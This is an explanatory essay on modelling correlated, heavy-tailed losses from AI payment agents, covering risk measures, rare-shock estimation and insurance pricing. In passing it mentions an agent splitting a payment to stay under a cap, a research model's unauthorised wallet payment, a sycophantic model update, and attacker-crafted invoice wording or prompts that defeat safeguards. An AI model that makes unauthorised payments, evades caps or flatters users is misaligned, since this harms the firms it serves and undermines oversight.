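If losses are independent and heavy-tailed, an extreme total usually comes from one very large loss. Suppose a day has ten failures with the Pareto sizes above. The chance that one of them costs more than $10,000 is about 0.23%. The total would also pass $10,000 if two failures each cost more than $5,000, but the chance of that is only about 0.002%.

If losses instead follow an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, the chance that one given loss exceeds *x* equals the chance that two given losses both exceed *x*/2. Ten failures contain 45 pairs, so a high total is more likely to come from two moderately large losses than from one very large loss.

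Mathematicians call the heavy-tailed pattern the principle of a single big jump. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) summarises it as follows: the chance of a large sum is of the same order as the chance of a large maximum. For a random number of losses, this leads to a simple approximation that Shevchenko reviews:

P(*S* > *x*) ≈ E[*K*] · P(*X* > *x*)

The approximation is exact only in the limit of very large *x*, and how large *x* must be before it becomes useful depends on the distribution. Shevchenko tested it on totals of 100 lognormal losses on average. It worked well in the far tail when the logarithm of the loss had a standard deviation of 2, and very badly when that standard deviation was 1.

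Hua and colleagues used 1.2, which is close to the bad case. For the firm with 10 failures a day, the approximation gives a 99.9% level of about $4,700 instead of roughly $6,000. If all 5,000 simulated jobs went ahead, it would give about $15,300, less than a fifth of their average total loss of $84,000. The approximation falls so short because the ordinary losses from 750 failures add up to far more than any single loss is likely to reach.

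Clustered failures produce extreme totals from ordinary losses. In the earlier example of a shared shock, a faulty update causes 500 failures on one day in 2,000. With the same Pareto sizes, those 500 failures together cost about $56,000 on average, and the largest is typically about $3,000, or 5% of the total.

A cap on transaction size therefore works well against only one of these two dangers. If the firm limits every payment to $1,000, any loss that would have been larger is reduced to $1,000.

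| | No cap | $1,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures: loss not exceeded on 99.9% of days | $18,500 | $3,300 |
| Shared shock: average loss on the day of the shock | $56,000 | $49,000 |

The cap removes more than 80% of the extreme loss when failures are independent, but only 13% of the loss from the shock, because few of the 500 payments were above $1,000. Limiting that loss requires a cap on the day's total. Insurance software such as *GEMAct* (2023) lets an actuary apply a limit to each loss, to the total, or to both.

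A cap on payment size can turn the risk of one large loss into the risk of many correlated smaller ones. If an agent splits a $10,000 payment into ten payments of $1,000 to stay under the cap, one wrong account number makes all ten fail, and the firm still loses $10,000.

### When failures are likelier where more is at stake

The variance formula assumes that the number of losses is independent of their size. Actuaries call these two quantities frequency and severity. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook, gives examples of causes that affect only one of them. Looser standards for accepting customers can increase the number of claims, and inflation can increase their size.

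Other causes affect both the number of losses and their size. *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* (2019) found a significant negative association between the two in real insurance data, so policyholders with more claims tended to have smaller ones. An insurer that ignored this association could make biased decisions.

For AI agents, the association could easily be positive, because a thief who can manipulate an agent will prefer one with a large payment to make. Suppose the firm's failure rate still averages 0.1% but is proportional to payment size. There are still 10 failures a day, but with the lognormal sizes, the average loss per failure rises from $112 to $473, and the expected daily loss rises from about $1,120 to $4,730. Unlike correlation between failures, this dependence changes the average loss as well as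 the tail. Hua and colleagues drew each job's size and failure probability independently, which excludes this dependence.

Nagaraj and Lee consider a stronger case, in which an attack makes several things worse at once. They estimate expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity after any recovery, and its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. They simulate 500,000 episodes, each a customer session in which an agent takes 12 consequential steps. An attacker interferes in 3% of episodes. The table gives the main assumptions for financial losses.

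| | Normal episode | Attacked episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action at each step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Share of the loss that can be recovered | 85% | 25% |
| Blast radius (multiplier) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Chance that an irreversible transfer occurs | 0.5% | 10% |

The irreversible transfers have a median size of $80,000, and none of that money can be recovered. (The model's other results suggest that the chance of such a transfer applies to each harmful action, not to each episode.)

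Multiplying the averages of the factors gives an expected loss of $838 per episode. Calculating the factors jointly within each episode gives $1,775, more than twice as much. The value at risk is $16,764 at the 1% level and $373,084 at the 0.1% level, which is 210 times the expected loss of $1,775. Attacks start 3% of episodes but account for 98% of the worst 1%.

Nagaraj and Lee describe these parameters as illustrative, so the dollar figures are not estimates for any real agent. Most of the gap comes from the assumption that one attack changes every factor together. Over 12 steps, an attack raises the chance of at least one harmful action from about 5% to 91%, a factor of 19. The unrecoverable share of the loss rises from 15% to 75%, a factor of 5, and the blast radius rises by a factor of 2.5. Together, these changes make the expected recoverable-type loss about 240 times as high in an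 attacked episode as in a normal one. Multiplying averages misses this effect because it mostly pairs the high blast radius of attacked episodes with the low failure rate of normal ones.

The most extreme losses depend on a separate assumption that some transfers are both very large and irreversible. Without such transfers, the 99.9% figure would be much lower, even if attacks still changed all the other factors together. A firm applying the model would therefore need its own data on how often attacks succeed and on the largest transfer an agent can make without approval.

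### Which risk measure still works?

Expected shortfall is more informative than value at risk when the worst losses are rarer than the chosen probability level, or when losses beyond that level vary greatly in size. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the value at risk at the 1% level is about $17,000, but the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes is about $166,000. Those episodes therefore account for about $1,660 of the $1,775 expected loss, or 94%.

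The choice of measure can also determine whether a safeguard appears to work. Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of $2,500, then added more human review and measures to reverse or contain harmful actions. The value at risk eventually fell below the limit, but the expected shortfall never did. Even without safeguards, irreversible transfers were rare enough to fall within the worst 1% of outcomes, so the value at risk did not reflect their size. The safeguards made these transfers rarer, but each remaining one typically cost about $80,000, which kept the average loss in the worst 1% above the limit.

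For a Pareto distribution with tail index *α*, expected shortfall is *α*/(*α* − 1) times value at risk. The ratio is 3 for an index of 1.5 and 11 for an index of 1.1, and it grows without limit as the index approaches 1. At or below 1, expected shortfall is infinite. Chen and Wang point out that value at risk is always finite, so it can rank such losses when expected shortfall can't. The average of any real record is also finite, but when the mean is infinite, that average keeps growing as larger losses arrive.

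A finite value at risk can still be too unstable to use, because it can change greatly with a small change in the tail index. If the smallest loss is $10, the loss that only one failure in 10,000 exceeds is about $5 million with a tail index of 0.7 and about $46 million with an index of 0.6. Both indices are within the range reported for cyber losses.

An agent can't lose more than the money and credit it can access, so real losses have a finite mean. But with a tail this heavy, the mean depends largely on the maximum loss. With a smallest loss of $10 and a tail index of 0.7, the average loss is about $240 if each loss is capped at $10,000 and about $1,030 if the cap is $1 million. An insurer can't estimate either average well from ordinary losses alone, and needs to know the balance and credit limit behind each agent.

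Infinite-mean losses also reverse the usual benefit of pooling. With a tail index of 0.7, the extreme losses of a pool of 100 independent risks are about 720 times those of one risk, compared with 100 times if all the losses were always identical. Chen and Wang describe a stronger result for Pareto losses with an index of 1 or less. Spreading a fixed exposure over several independent losses, rather than putting it all on one, raises the chance of exceeding any given amount. Value at risk is then higher at every level under independence than under perfect dependence. A cap on each loss restores the benefit of pooling, but only once the pool is large enough for ordinary losses to outweigh the few that reach the cap.

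## How much can data reveal about rare joint failures?

A firm that handles 10,000 transactions a day collects a million records in 100 days, which is plenty for estimating its ordinary failure rate. But a shared shock affects a whole day's transactions at once, so the million records provide only 100 observations for estimating how often shocks happen.

### Counting days instead of transactions

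In the running example, a shock occurs on one day in 2,000 and makes 5% of that day's transactions fail. The chance that 100 days contain no shock is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. In that case, the firm would typically count about 975 failures, enough to estimate its ordinary failure rate to within about 6%, but it would have no sign that shocks exist.

The rule of three gives the highest plausible shock rate when a record contains no shocks. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent periods, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Drug-safety researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

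After 100 days without a shock, the upper limit on the shock rate is 3% of days, which is 60 times the true rate in the example. At that rate, shocks would cause 15 failures a day on average, more than all the ordinary failures. To rule out a rate of one day in 2,000, the firm would need about 6,000 days without a shock, or more than 16 years.

The firm's reserve depends heavily on which shock rate is true, and 100 quiet days hardly help to choose between them.

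| Shock frequency | Chance of 100 days without a shock | Average failures over the worst 0.1% of days |
|---|---|---|
| One day in 10,000 | 99% | about 70 |
| One day in 2,000 | 95% | 261 |
| One day in 1,000 | 90% | about 500 |

A firm that applies the rule of three to transactions instead of days can greatly underestimate its failure rate. Suppose all of a day's 10,000 transactions fail together on one day in 1,000, and none fail otherwise. There is a 90% chance that the first 100 days contain no failures. After those million transactions without a failure, the rule would give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, when the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

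A count of zero failures also depends on how thoroughly someone looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. OpenAI found its research model's unauthorised wallet payment only after three months, so a payment firm's most recent days with no recorded failures may include failures it hasn't found yet.

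### Effective sample size

Statisticians summarise the effect of clustering with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would estimate the average failure rate equally well. For *n* transactions in clusters of *m*, with a failure correlation of *r* within each cluster and none between clusters, it is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The denominator is the same factor by which correlation multiplies the binomial variance. In the shock example, *r* is 0.0012 and each day is a cluster of 10,000, so the denominator is about 13 and a million transactions provide about as much information as 77,000 independent ones. Handling more transactions each day would barely help, because the effective sample size could not exceed the number of days divided by *r*, or about 83,000.

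The formula requires the true correlation, which the firm has to estimate from the same records. In the 95% of 100-day records that contain no shock, the firm would estimate a correlation close to zero and conclude that its million transactions were as informative as a million independent ones. Days may not be independent either. Anthropic's routing bug lasted about a month, so an analyst should count it as one event rather than 30 bad days.

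Banks have the same problem with safe borrowers, who may go years without a default. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* suggests using an upper confidence limit as the estimated default rate when there have been no defaults. For 1,000 independent loans observed for one year, the 95% limit is 0.3%. If the loans follow the threshold model with a latent correlation of 0.2, the limit rises to about 2.2%, because the lack of defaults may be due to favorable conditions that year that affected all the loans.

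The choice of confidence level is arbitrary, and *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) proposes a method that avoids choosing one. Its estimates were comparable to upper limits at confidence levels between 50% and 75% when correlation was low, and at 75% or more when correlation was higher.

### Checks for clustering

A firm can look for clustering in its own records, starting with the variance of its daily failure counts divided by their mean. If failures are independent, this ratio is close to 1, and over 100 days it exceeds about 1.24 by chance only 5% of the time. The check is very sensitive when the failure rate varies smoothly, and with 10,000 transactions a day it would then detect a failure correlation of 0.00004 about four times in five.

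Comparing raw daily failure counts requires roughly the same number of transactions every day, because busy days bring more failures even if the failure rate is constant. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, describes the use of subscription software, including AI services, as bursty, with a variance well above the mean. If volume varies this way, the firm should compare each day's failures with the number expected for that day's volume.

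Grouping failures by day can hide the fact that they always hit the same customers. In the earlier example of an agent that always fails the same 20 of 100 customers, the daily count never varies, so the daily ratio is zero. Over 30 days, those 20 customers have 30 failures each and the rest have none, so the ratio by customer is 24. But a high ratio by customer doesn't necessarily mean that failures spread or share a cause, because some customers may have harder work.

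Grouping by model version can reveal a bad update but would not isolate a server fault. During the Claude bugs of August 2025, customers who used the same model through different clouds had very different experiences.

A firm can also check whether failures tend to follow failures. The table shows what it would expect to find in 100 days under four of the earlier models if one agent carried out all the transactions in order.

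| Source of clustering | Variance-to-mean ratio by day | Failure rate just after a failure | Expected back-to-back failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Failure rate varies smoothly by day | 13 | 0.22% | 2 |
| Agent switches into a faulty regime | 5.8 | 4.9% | 49 |
| Shared shock that has not yet happened | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |

Counting back-to-back failures reveals the faulty regime immediately, but it is nearly useless for detecting a failure rate that varies by day, because two such pairs can't be distinguished from the one expected by chance. The firm should also sort the log by agent before it runs this check. If 100 agents work at the same time and the log mixes their transactions at random, the next record usually belongs to another agent, and the measured failure rate just after a failure drops from 4.9% to about 0.15%.

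The check can be extended to later transactions. Bhardwaj and colleagues added up the correlations between each mission and the next ten to calculate how much they would raise the variance. Ten steps are still too few when dependence fades slowly. For the faulty regime in the table, which lasts 50 transactions on average, using ten steps would give a variance 1.9 times the binomial variance instead of 5.8 times.

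Clustered standard errors allow for clustering without a model of its cause. An ordinary standard error treats each transaction as separate evidence. The clustered version first finds the total deviation in each cluster:

standard error = √(Σ(*K*ᵢ − *n*ᵢ*p̂*)²) / *n*

Here cluster *i* has *K*ᵢ failures among *n*ᵢ transactions, and *p̂* is the overall failure rate. For the rate that varies smoothly by day, the clustered standard error after 100 days is about 0.011 percentage points, compared with 0.003 for the ordinary standard error. The clustered standard error is reliable only if there are many independent clusters. A firm that clusters by customer would overlook a fault that hits all customers on the same day, and one that clusters by model version might have only five clusters.

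None of these checks can detect the shared shock before it happens. Over 100 days, the daily ratio would easily reveal the smoothly varying rate, but it has a 95% chance of showing no sign of a shock with the same failure correlation.

### When more data make the answer worse

Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that fitting a model of dependence to fill the gaps in a firm's data can fail in a way that gets worse as the firm collects more data.

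Their example has three agents that each succeed on 60% of missions, and any two of them both succeed on 46.5%. A Gaussian copula fitted to these numbers predicts that all three succeed on 39.2% of missions. But the pairwise rates don't determine the rate for all three, which could be as low as 33.0%. The first and second agents both succeed on 46.5% of missions, as do the first and third. Both groups of missions fall within the 60% on which the first agent succeeds, so they must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33.0% of all missions.

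The copula's error about joint failure is the same size. It predicts that all three agents fail 20.4% of the time, but if all three succeed only 33.0% of the time, then all three fail 26.5% of the time.

Suppose the true chance that all three succeed is 33.0%, and an analyst calculates a 95% lower limit for it. The analyst fits the copula, then uses the bootstrap, which refits it to many random resamples of the data to see how much the answer varies. The answers vary less with more data, so the gap between the estimate and the lower limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The copula's error of 6.2 percentage points does not shrink, so with enough data the lower limit ends up above the true figure.

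Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this 200 times at each of four sample sizes. For comparison, they repeated the test with data actually drawn from a Gaussian copula.

| Missions in the sample | Limit is valid: copula is wrong | Limit is valid: copula is right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

An analyst who knew only the success rates of single agents and pairs could not tell which column applied. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that an earlier version of their work reported a collapse in data drawn from the Gaussian copula itself, where none should occur.

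Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians have long known that a wrong model gives biased answers. Their simulation uses the most damaging distribution that matches the pairwise data, so it doesn't show how wrong a typical copula would be. Chen's measurements of 67 models are better evidence on that point, because a copula fitted to the pairwise data predicted less than half of the joint failures. The theorem applies only if the model overstates reliability, and a wrong model can also understate it.

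### What a guarantee costs

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead consider every joint distribution that fits the measurements and report the worst one. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The probabilities of these patterns are unknown, but they cannot be negative, must add up to 1, and must match the measured success rates. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best or worst value under constraints like these, then finds the lowest possible chance that all four succeed.

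To allow for sampling error, the method replaces each measured rate with a confidence interval. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% probability, they all contain the true rates. If they do, the true distribution is among those considered, so the reported minimum cannot exceed the true reliability.

One test of this method used 717 missions with four copies of one model, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of missions. With ten measurements, one for each agent and one for each pair, the guaranteed reliability was 24.55%. Adding the rates at which each group of three succeeded together raised it to 41.16%. Most of the remaining gap to 53.3% comes from sampling error, because exact measurements of the same 14 rates would have guaranteed 52.7%.

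An insurer that priced the work at the guaranteed figure would assume that at least one agent fails on 58.8% of missions, instead of the measured 46.7%, which would raise its expected claims by about a quarter. If the guarantee used only data on single agents and pairs, expected claims would be about 60% above the measured level. Customers might reasonably refuse to pay that much extra for uncertainty that a longer test could reduce.

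If all the agents have worked on the same missions, as they had here, the insurer can do better with a simpler calculation. Counting how often all four succeeded gives a lower limit of about 50%. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend this count whenever it is available. Their linear program is for cases where nobody has run the whole group together.

The guarantee requires even more data when failures are rare. If none of the four agents had failed in 717 missions, the method would still allow a 1.2% chance that at least one fails on the next mission. Lowering that to 0.1% would take about 8,400 missions without a failure. The number of patterns also doubles with each added agent, so the method suits a few agents on one task but could not cover 10,000 separate transactions.

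Both the linear program and the direct count assume that missions are independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this by reducing the sample size by a third, as if clustering had raised the variance by half, and no guaranteed figure fell by more than 2.7 percentage points. This adjustment accounts for mild clustering like that found during a single day of testing, but not for a shock that did not occur that day.

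They also describe a test that doesn't need independence and lets a firm check its results as often as it likes. The firm starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each mission's success. After each mission, it multiplies the stake by

1 + *λ*(*y* − *p*₀)

where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *p*₀ is the target reliability and *λ* is the size of the bet. If the chance of success never rises above the target, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however the missions depend on each other. A stake of 20 is therefore good evidence that the agent beat the target.

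But it may have done so only for a while. In one check, the stake crossed the threshold after 14 missions, and the certificate remained valid through 340 consecutive failures. This is correct, because the certificate concerns only what had already happened. A firm needs different evidence to know whether its agent is still reliable.

### The debate over ultra-reliable software

Software engineers have argued about the same problem for decades. The best-known case is the requirement that some aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) doubted that anyone could show in advance that a program met this target. They accepted that the target itself could make sense. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over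 30 years.

They assumed that failures arrive at an unknown constant rate, about which the observer has no prior information. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of another *t* hours without failure is 50% when *t* equals *t*₀. An engineer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion, which would take one computer about 114,000 years. Strong prior evidence would shorten the test, but the engineer would then be relying more on that evidence than on the test.

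After the firm's 100 quiet days, the formula gives a 50% chance of a shock in the next 100. If the true rate is one day in 2,000, the chance is only 5%. Assuming complete ignorance is therefore expensive for an insurer, but the insurer would need other evidence to justify a more favourable assumption.

Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testing for nearly 12 times as long raised the average time between failures by a factor of less than four. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

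Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and wrote that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, but that shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They said the limit on the reliability anyone can establish depends on the system and the evidence, and denied having fixed it at a figure such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

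Critics had drawn opposite conclusions from the same argument. Some engineers thought that assigning probabilities to design faults wasted money and encouraged self-delusion, and wanted better development practices instead. Others used the argument to defend existing certification, which already relied on good practice without requiring proof of the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini replied that neither side could show whose practices were safer without estimating how often the resulting systems would fail.

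*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most critical software, even though it recognises that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate this way.

### What if the tests are not independent?

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so a longer failure-free record always increases confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a longer failure-free record can reduce confidence if the assessor has even slight doubts that the tests are independent.

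In their model, each test fails with probability *x*, and a failure follows a failure with probability *λ*. The chance of passing *n* tests in a row is

(1 − *x*) · (1 − (1 − *λ*)*x*/(1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹

If the tests are independent, *λ* equals *x* and this becomes (1 − *x*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows. If *λ* is 1, every test repeats the first result, so the chance of passing them all is 1 − *x* for any number of tests. Software with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 could then have an almost 99.99% chance of passing a billion tests.

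Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who wants to know whether software's failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, a target from the safety system of a British nuclear power station. The assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the test results are positively dependent. Many sets of detailed beliefs are consistent with this, and Salako and Zhao calculated the lowest confidence in meeting the target that any of them would justify. As tests without failures accumulate, that confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. Imperfect software with independent tests would eventually have failed, so a very long record without failures is increasingly strong evidence that the tests all repeat the same result.

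The fall in confidence does not imply a high failure rate, because the most pessimistic beliefs place the dependence on software that only just misses the target. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) also showed that confidence levels off well above zero if the software might be faultless. If the assessor starts with 70% confidence that there are no faults and a 5% chance of positive dependence, it levels off at about 93%. This result would rarely apply to language models, because few people would give one any chance of being faultless.

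The same work found that a record with some failures can justify more confidence than one with none. Isolated failures show that the tests do not all repeat one result, and that someone would notice a failure. The payment firm's 975 scattered failures are reassuring in this sense, but they provide little evidence about a rare shock. Salako and Zhao also note that their model cannot represent software updates that add or remove faults. The more recent *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case chance of future operation without failure, but it again assumes independent trials.

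### Borrowed data and invented disasters

If a firm's own records contain no shocks, it can use evidence from other companies or other kinds of software. Ten unrelated providers produce ten provider-days of records every day, so collecting 6,000 provider-days takes less than two years. Pooling the records this way depends on all ten providers having about the same shock rate.

Published incidents give a rough idea of what borrowing can achieve. Suppose Anthropic's bugs of August 2025 and OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 were the only serious faults at the two companies that year. Two incidents in two provider-years give an estimated rate of one a year, more than five times the rate in the running example. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in eight years to one every three or four months.

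Even this wide range does not account for how the incidents came to light. The two companies were chosen because they had reported faults, which makes the rate look too high, though faults that companies never reported have the opposite effect. Neither company said how many payments went wrong, so the incidents are even less informative about severity.

Cloud outages have a longer record, which can show which customers depend on the same servers and how long repairs take. But an outage usually stops a payment, whereas a faulty model may complete the wrong one. An insurer that used outage data to estimate losses from unauthorised payments could misjudge both their frequency and size.

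Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that software engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two products are. A long record of reliable operation can also end abruptly. They mention US telephone switches that reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

A stress scenario doesn't require past examples. The firm imagines an event, such as an update that makes 5% of payments fail, and works out the loss, which was about $56,000 in the earlier example. It can also measure the severity of some events by giving its agents a faulty model or a forged invoice in a test environment. Such tests can reveal connections nobody had noticed, such as two suppliers that use the same servers.

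A scenario exercise can't show how often the event will happen. Someone has to choose a probability, and the firm's expected shortfall depends heavily on that choice. Scenarios also cover only what people think to include. A firm that planned for bad models in 2025 might easily have left out a change in how a provider spread traffic among its servers.

Scenarios are therefore most useful for finding how large a loss would ruin a firm, and borrowed data is most useful for checking whether the assumed frequency of such a loss is absurd. A precise premium based on either would be hard to defend.

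### Why the past may not repeat

Both the rule of three and its Bayesian alternatives assume that the future resembles the period when the data were collected. Attackers undermine that assumption because they choose their inputs. Suppose one invoice in a million has wording that makes an agent pay the wrong account. A test on 10,000 ordinary invoices has a 1% chance of including such an invoice. An attacker who finds the wording can put it in every invoice they send and target every firm that uses the same agent.

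A record of few attacks may also mean only that attackers had better targets. As agents handle larger payments, the reward for finding a weakness grows, even if the agents have not changed. Past attack rates are more useful for predicting attacks that use old methods, such as stolen passwords, than attacks that use a method nobody has tried yet.

After a model update, part of the earlier record no longer applies. If a provider changes its model every two months, the firm never has more than about 60 days of experience with the current version, so the lowest upper bound the rule of three can give for the shock rate is about 5% of days. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that a model upgrade invalidates their certificate.

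Discarding all the old evidence would be too strict if there is good reason to think the new conditions are no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of it an assessor can keep. In its example, a self-driving car has operated in winter and now has to operate in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter and, for each season, 80% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 situations.

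Under the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with this, 1,000 winter situations without a failure were worth only about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. Added to 200 failure-free summer situations, the winter ones raised confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 84% to 90%. More winter evidence would have added little, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. The car's software stays the same in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work.

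The history of previous updates may be more relevant to judging a new update than the number of past transactions. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and there is no prior information, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, after 20 good updates in a row, the next one has a 4.5% chance of being bad. They consider the formula optimistic because it assumes that every new product is like the previous ones.

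A firm can learn more about an update by introducing it gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars, in which operators limit the risk at first and relax the limits as safe operation builds confidence. If the payment firm sends 1% of its transactions through a new version, it gets 100 results a day. An update that makes 5% of payments fail would then have a 99.4% chance of causing at least one failure on the first day. But the firm still has to recognise the failure. OpenAI's sycophantic update, for example, looked good in a small trial. A trial also can't reveal an attack that begins after the update has reached everyone.

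## What do these models change in pricing, reserves and exposure limits?

An insurer that covers AI agents' mistakes has to set a premium and hold enough money for bad years. Gomes writes the two requirements as separate conditions, for sellers of subscription software who face a similar problem. If *L* is the total loss over a period, *I* is the premium income and *R* is the reserve, then

*I* ≥ (1 + *η*) · E[*L*]

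P(*L* > *I* + *R*) ≤ *α*

Here *η* is a safety margin, and *α* is the insurer's maximum acceptable chance of running out of money. The premium condition depends on *L* only through its mean, whereas the reserve condition depends on its tail.

### Equal premiums, unequal capital

Suppose an insurer covers every failure for a year at the firm with 10,000 transactions a day, and each failure costs $112. The firm expects 3,650 failures, so a fair premium is about $409,000. The premium is the same whether failures are independent or, as in the earlier example, a shared shock makes 5% of payments fail on one day in 2,000.

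The insurer also needs capital to cover above-average losses. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), rules typically require enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. The table shows the capital needed for one such firm and for each of 100 firms that all use the same model.

| | Independent failures | Shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| Fair premium per firm | $409,000 | $409,000 |
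| Capital if the insurer covers one firm | $17,500 | $104,000 |
| Capital per firm if it covers 100 | $1,700 | $100,000 |

With 100 customers, the shock multiplies the capital the insurer needs by almost 60. Each shock hits all its customers on the same day, and the insurer has to be ready for two shocks in one year because the chance of two or more is about 1.5%.

Investors want a return on the capital they put at risk, and the insurer adds that return to the premium. A 10% annual return adds about $170 to each firm's premium under independence and $10,000 with the shared shock. The shared shock therefore raises the price by only about 2.5%, even though it requires much more capital. The increase is greater if shocks are rarer and worse. If half of all payments fail on one day in 20,000 (about once in 55 years), shocks still cause 2.5% of failures on average. But the insurer needs about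 $549,000 of capital per firm, more than the fair premium, and the price rises by 13%.

The fair premium rises if failures trigger further failures or are more likely when more money is at stake, because either effect increases the average loss.

The capital an insurer needs for a new customer also depends on which models its existing customers use. If the insurer with 100 customers adds a firm that uses the same model as the others, it needs about $100,000 more capital, but little more than $1,000 if the new firm uses an unrelated model with independent shocks.

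Trout and colleagues propose a formula that multiplies the expected loss by adjustments for the agent's design, the customer's industry and accumulation risk, which is the insurer's exposure to many claims from a single cause. They call accumulation the most uncertain part of the price and don't say how to calculate its adjustment. An insurer that based this adjustment only on the new customer would charge both firms the same.

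### How insurers treat accumulation risk

Trout and colleagues include staff of insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, and the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). They sort accumulation risk into single points of failure, outside triggers that hit otherwise separate systems, and failures that emerge when agents interact. The table pairs the main sources of risk they identify with the closest models from earlier sections.

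| Source of accumulation | Example | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared supplier | A flaw at one of the three AI companies with over 80% of the business market | Shared shock |
| Weakness common to many models | A prompt that defeats every model's safeguards | Common mode |
| Change in the law | A court ruling that makes more firms liable | Shared jump in the cost of each failure |
| Agents that influence each other | A malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent | Self-exciting process |

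A legal change, unlike the other sources, can make claims arrive together even if the failures were independent. Suppose courts have always made shoppers pay for their agents' mistakes, and one ruling moves that cost to retailers. The agents fail no more often than before, but every retailer's insurer faces claims it didn't price. Trout and colleagues say that unforeseen changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. An insurer that measured only the correlation between failures would miss this risk.

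They also list reasons why a fault at one supplier may not reach everyone. AI companies run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep a backup from another provider. But a backup helps more in an outage than after a bad update, because a firm notices at once if its agent stops paying but may not notice for weeks that the agent is paying the wrong people.

Insurers already carry some of this risk without having priced it. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in ordinary policies that do not mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage, and much of it is in cyber, professional liability and general liability policies. The percentage can only be a rough estimate, because Trout and colleagues also describe portfolio managers as having no data on their AI exposure.

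Its evidence that underwriters are too relaxed is also weak. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. But a firm can manage its AI risk adequately without such a system, and many insured firms may not use autonomous agents.

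Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts such wording, defines generative AI broadly enough to include a chatbot that writes text and an agent that moves money. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have so far approved more than 80% of these forms. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage. An agent that pays the wrong supplier is more likely to cause a claim under a cyber or professional policy, so exclusions in those policies would matter more for payment errors.

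A few insurers sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues recommend that such policies exclude losses caused by the underlying model's provider, at least for now. In the running example, this exclusion would lower the fair premium by about 2.5% and the capital by about 98%, because the insurer would still cover ordinary failures but customers would bear the losses from the shared shock. A customer who compared only premiums would see little sign of this loss of coverage.

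The exclusion would also be hard to apply. To find out whether the model or the customer's own software caused a mistake, an adjuster may need detailed logs and have to rerun the agent's prompts on the bare model. Even then, the cause of some mistakes would remain unclear. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's routing bug, the firm expected 24 failures on a bad day instead of 10. About 14 of the 24 would be due to the provider, but the insurer might be unable to identify them.

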